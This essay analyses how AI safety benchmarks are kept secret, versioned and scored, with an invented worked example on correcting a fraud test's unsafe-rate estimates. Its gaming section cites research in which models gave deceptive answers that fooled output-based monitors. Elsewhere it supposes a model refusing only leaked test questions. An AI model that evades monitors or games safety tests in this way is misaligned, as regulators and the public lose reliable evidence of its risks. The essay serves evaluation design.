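A published test question soon loses its value because developers train their models on much of the internet, and the question ends up in the training data even if nobody intends to cheat. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but a model that had learned to program, not just memorised solutions, should have solved a few of the recent ones.

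Leaks can spoil a safety score in the same way. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the fraud questions it has never seen, but has learned in training to refuse every question that leaked. If half of a benchmark's questions have leaked, the measured rate is 10%. The model then looks twice as safe as it would be against a real fraudster, who writes his own requests.

Even if the questions are kept off the internet, the developer could still record them during the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Its makers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept a fully private set away from the company's servers.

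Publishing a test can also be dangerous. A thorough test of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon has to ask about the difficult steps, and its answer key explains them. Questions about unpatched software vulnerabilities carry a similar risk. Dangerous information can't be withdrawn once it is published, so this is a stronger reason for secrecy than leaks into training data, which an evaluator can deal with by replacing the leaked questions.

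DualChem, a recent US government test, follows this reasoning. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, built with NIST's AI centre, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale kept the questions from developers and tested about 30 leading models on them. Models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be used for harm.

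Outsiders have to trust Scale on much of this, and Scale has a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues, discussing the company's other tests, point out that Scale also supplies training data to AI developers. If the data resembles the test questions, Scale's customers could score better without anyone leaking a question.

### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which a benchmark's content is hidden and its design is published. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula for combining the results. The design is the construct that the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so.

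Their main precedent is the SAT, an American college admission exam. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed exam specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Similarly, NIST keeps the photographs used in its face recognition tests secret but publishes its protocols, each product's error rates and its findings on demographic bias.

This division makes sense for the questions, but it hides too much of the scoring. Truong and colleagues would conceal thresholds and the formula for combining results because developers can tune their models to a known formula, as they could on Chatbot Arena. They cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer doesn't tell a worker how much each part of the job counts, so the worker has to put some effort into every part. Secrecy can work better than the best open scheme if the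 worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which parts come easily. By analogy, a developer that didn't know whether cyberattacks or biological weapons counted for more would have to guard against both.

A regulator can get much the same effect openly by setting a separate limit for each danger, so that a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. Hiding the threshold also does more harm in regulation than on a leaderboard. A score means little without the rule that produced it, and a developer punished for exceeding a secret limit could fairly complain. Truong and colleagues seem undecided, since elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things to publish.

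Some researchers would publish everything and constantly add new questions to stay ahead of leaks. This could work where a computer can generate questions from a template, but it is much less practical where a specialist needs days to write each one.

### Privacy for both sides

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy" problem, which arises when the developer and the evaluator each need something the other wants to hide. A developer wants to keep its model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), design and training data private, but an evaluator could use the training data to tell whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. The developer, for its part, wants to watch the evaluator's work to check that it stays within the agreed limits, which could expose the evaluator's private questions and sometimes its methods.

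Bucknall and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers have been better protected than evaluators. Some developers offer not to retain an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator can't verify that they keep the promise. And where testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can decline the test.

They discuss three ways out:

- A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and pass on only what each side needs to know.
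- Cryptography might one day prove that a developer isn't recording the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no existing work that does this.
- Secure hardware could run the test without exposing either side's secrets. An early demonstration worked, though it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

The intermediary is the only one that needs no new technology. NIST's programme for testing models on secret data already works roughly like this. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published in July, data owners submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and the agency runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. It will treat both sides' material as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that isn't officially secret, according to NIST's *FAQs*. That protection may not satisfy a company whose model cost billions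 of dollars. The programme is also tiny so far, having opened with three tests and results from one model. Its first subjects are quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, none of which concerns AI safety.

Secrecy towards developers can also make a test less thorough. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. This would only partly solve the problem, because some knowledge of how to get the most out of a model is hard to write down. But an evaluator can discuss its methods with the developer's staff without showing them the test questions.

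*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for the evidence behind safety claims in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish everything if it is safe to do so. If it isn't, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If it is too sensitive even for that, they could mention the result as background, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Reviewers would check whether the secrecy was necessary.

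A regulator could adopt the same rule for licensed verifiers. A verifier could keep its questions from the public, but a test would count towards a pass only if a cleared outsider had examined it. Governments employ people with security clearance, so very few tests should be too sensitive to review.

### Ten requirements for a shared tool

Hartmann and colleagues drew up their ten requirements for a successor to Perspective API in response to its failures.

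| Requirement | Kind | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Technical | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each version a number |
| Validity | Technical | State what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Technical | Take into account who is speaking, to whom and after what |
| Uncertainty | Technical | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
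| Multilinguality | Technical | Test every supported language and report each one separately |
| Independence | Governance | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Governance | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Governance | Define the construct with the people affected, and record where they disagree |
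| Accountability | Governance | Have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changed |
| Sustainability | Governance | Spread the funding so that no single funder's exit ends the service |

Hartmann and colleagues think seven of the ten apply to any measuring tool. In their view, uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people dispute the construct, and contextuality is specific to abusive language. I would hesitate to drop contextuality for AI safety, because a question about explosives means something different when a mining engineer asks it than when someone who has just described a grudge does.

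A tool can keep its questions secret and still meet the requirements, because the transparency requirement is for an outside audit, not publication. Some requirements are also much harder to meet than others. Anyone can number a tool's versions within a day, but showing that a score measures "dangerous help with chemistry" could take experts years.

### How the existing candidates compare

| Tool | Owner | What it supplies | Versions | What outsiders can't see |
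|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Software for running tests | Numbered releases | Nothing in the software itself |
| Evaluation harness | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | Software and test tasks | A number for each task | Nothing in the software itself |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry-backed nonprofit | Questions, scorer and grades | Numbered releases | The official questions and scorer |
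| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Meta and Google | Scorers | Numbered models, but often unnumbered instructions | Much of the training data |
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | A scorer | A "latest" label that can point to a new model | The model and its training data |

Inspect and EleutherAI's harness mainly send questions to a model, collect the answers and calculate scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends shared software like Inspect because it reduces one-off programming errors and helps others repeat a test. EleutherAI's harness keeps particularly good records of changes. Contributors must raise a task's version number whenever a change would affect comparisons, and must record the date and describe the change. Good software makes a measurement repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that the test measures what it is supposed to.

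AILuminate comes closest to a complete reference tool. It grades how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in twelve categories, on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons publishes some practice questions but keeps private the questions and the group of scoring models used for official grades. Developers can therefore see what kind of test to expect but can't rehearse it, which is close to what Truong and colleagues want. However, outsiders can't test the official scorer on answers they choose, so they can't tell which mistakes it makes.

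MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations, and its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as a model of independence, accountability and lasting funding, because people from industry, universities and civil society share the work. This arrangement protects the benchmark from any one company, but less well from an interest that all the companies share, such as having a test that most of their products can pass.

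Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, which are classifiers that block harmful requests. Both have open weights, so a regulator can download a copy that the developer cannot alter and run it for as long as it likes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) notes that control over one's own safety tools reduces the risk from unexpected updates.

The user of a guard model gives it a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the policy define harm, and that people assign version numbers to their policies no more carefully than Jigsaw did to Perspective's models. A regulator could easily fix this by giving the model, policy and threshold a single version number. It would be harder to fix the fact that models that judge safety often keep applying the definition they learned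 in training when the written one changes. If the guard model came from Meta or Google, that company's own models would also need a different judge.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but it fails as a reference because OpenAI can replace the model behind the "latest" label. Perspective has the same weakness. The endpoint may well be a good product for filtering a website.

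An open tool can still be a poor reference. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it reproduces Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen, and its own documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets their requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Reproducibility looks easy to achieve with existing software and a downloaded judge model, but validity requires expert labels for each kind of harm.

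A company that no longer wants to run a tool can hand it to another organization. Dynabench, a platform where people help build tests by trying to fool a model, began at Meta, which transferred it to MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent group that could take over tools in this way. A regulator could also refuse to rely on a private scorer unless its owner had deposited a working copy with such a group. People could then still check old results if the owner went bankrupt or lost interest.

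### What official guidance covers

NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network built on it in July with more specific advice for outside evaluators. For example, the Network recommends changing a test's version number from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 after a major design change, to 1.1.0 after an addition, and to 1.0.1 after a bug fix. It also advises evaluators to compare an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and to log both the judge's decisions and the tested model's responses.

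The Network's guidance leaves out much of what a safety regulator would need. It excludes tests of safeguards (including whether a model refuses harmful requests), of AI agents, and of a model's tendency to misbehave. It also excludes studies of "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST has started work on uplift. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

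Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical analysis of benchmark results. NIST applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases this measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. Such methods help an evaluator tell a real change in a score from noise. To find out whether the model or the scorer changed, the evaluator also needs a fixed object to measure.

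### A reference protocol with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator wants a reference test for help with fraud. The protocol has four parts:

- A public specification defines harmful help and sets out the scorer's instructions, the threshold and the formula for adding up results. It includes some retired questions as examples.
- A trustee, such as NIST or a nonprofit with several funders, holds the live questions. It runs the tests, replaces some of the questions every few months and publishes the old ones if they are safe to publish.
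- The scorer has one version number that covers the judging model, its instructions and the threshold. The trustee keeps every version in working order, lets auditors run the current one and releases it when it retires.
- The trustee also keeps 1,000 saved answers from earlier models. Experts have labelled 200 of them unsafe and 800 safe. The trustee rescores all of them whenever the scorer changes, and publishes the results.

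The people who update the scorer must not see the 1,000 answers. Otherwise they could tune the new version to those answers, and its results would look better on them than on other answers. The International Network similarly advises evaluators to keep the data they use for adjustments separate from the data behind their final results.

Now suppose the trustee moves from version 1.0 of the scorer to version 1.1. All the figures in this table are invented.

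| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe saved answers flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Safe saved answers flagged, out of 800 | 40 | 16 |
| Share of all saved answers flagged | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| Reported unsafe rate of the model under test | 13.5% (last year's model) | 9.8% (this year's model) |

A developer could announce that its new model gives over a quarter fewer unsafe answers. But the new scorer also flags a fifth fewer of the saved answers, which haven't changed, so at least part of the improvement must come from the scorer. LLM judges can vary slightly from run to run, so the trustee would first run version 1.0 of the scorer on the saved answers several times. If those runs all flagged between 217 and 223 answers, the new scorer's count of 176 would clearly be a real change.

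The best correction is to rescore last year's model with version 1.1, provided the trustee saved its answers. If it didn't, the labels still allow an estimate. Version 1.1 catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The true unsafe rate is then

(reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For this year's model, the corrected rate is (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 10%. Version 1.0 catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%, so the corrected rate for last year's model is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), also 10%. The new model is no safer than the old one, but under a rule that capped the reported rate at 12%, the old model would have failed at 13.5% and the new one would have passed at 9.8%.

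Version 1.1 gives 944 correct verdicts on the saved answers, against 940 for version 1.0, so its makers could in good faith call it an improvement. But it misses 40 unsafe answers, up from 20, while raising 24 fewer false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed answer is, and people could use the published figures to argue about it.

If the new model answered 2,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval around its corrected figure of 10% runs from about 8% to 12%, including the uncertainty in the scorer's error rates. A regulator with a limit of 10% couldn't tell whether the model exceeded it. The formula also assumes that the scorer makes mistakes as often on the new model's answers as on the saved ones, which may be false if newer models write differently. The trustee should therefore have experts label a fresh sample from current models at every update, and keep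 the old set for comparison.

### Cost, speed and gaming

Hartmann and colleagues decline to estimate the cost of the system they want, saying only that funding is a serious obstacle because research grants end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. For the hypothetical fraud test, paying two experts $150 an hour to each spend ten minutes on every one of 1,000 answers would cost $50,000. Writing 2,000 questions at $500 apiece would add $1 million. These sums are large for a university group but trivial for the very large developers that would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. A levy on those developers, like the one suggested for verifiers' fees, could pay for the test. Tests of biological or cyber dangers would cost far more, though probably still little for these developers.

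Slow updating is a more worrying objection. NIST and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, and DualChem, its first benchmark, appeared twenty months later. One answer is for the trustee to replace questions every few months and the scorer once or twice a year, while the definition of harm changes rarely and through public consultation. Sharing code should also help. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that builders can update more often when open-source tasks and tools save them from starting afresh. The article appeared on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is reasonable.

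Developers could still game a test without seeing its questions. With the published instructions, a company could build its own copy of the scorer and train a model until its answers passed. The model might become safer, or it might learn to phrase harmful answers in ways the scorer missed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues in which models gave deceptive answers that fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tried.

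The fresh expert labels provide a check on this. If the scorer misses 20% of unsafe answers in the saved set but 50% of those from one company's new model, the trustee has good reason to investigate. The protocol also keeps the current scorer's weights with auditors and releases them only when the scorer is retired, to make an exact copy harder to build. The scorer is therefore not the fully open tool that Hartmann and colleagues want. A determined developer could probably build a close enough copy anyway, so human readers are the better defence.

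### A public monopoly

A public tool could become as dominant as a private one, and its mistakes would then affect everyone. Public ownership doesn't guarantee quality. New York City's DNA software, for example, was faulty. Governments also change what they want to measure. NIST's AI centre has had three names, and the first change removed the word "safety". A trustee with funders in several countries would depend less on any one government.

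NIST does not seem to want a single official test. Its draft framework of August 2026 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Hartmann and colleagues also prefer several specialised tools to one general one. However, results from custom tests are hard to compare.

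A regulator can allow a variety of tools and still compare their results if it uses the reference tool to check the others rather than as the only permitted test. NIST similarly sells chemical samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments. A licensed verifier could use its own secret scorer as long as the trustee could run it on the 1,000 saved answers. Suppose the scorer flags 190 of the 200 unsafe answers (95%) and 120 of the 800 safe ones (15%). It would report an unsafe rate of 23% for the model that the reference tool put at 9.8%. The same formula corrects the 23% to (0.23 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 10%.

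The conversion works only if both tools are meant to measure the same thing. If the verifier counts any discussion of fraud as harmful and the reference tool counts only usable instructions, the verifier's extra flags are not errors, and no formula can translate one score into the other. The regulator would have to decide which definition it meant.
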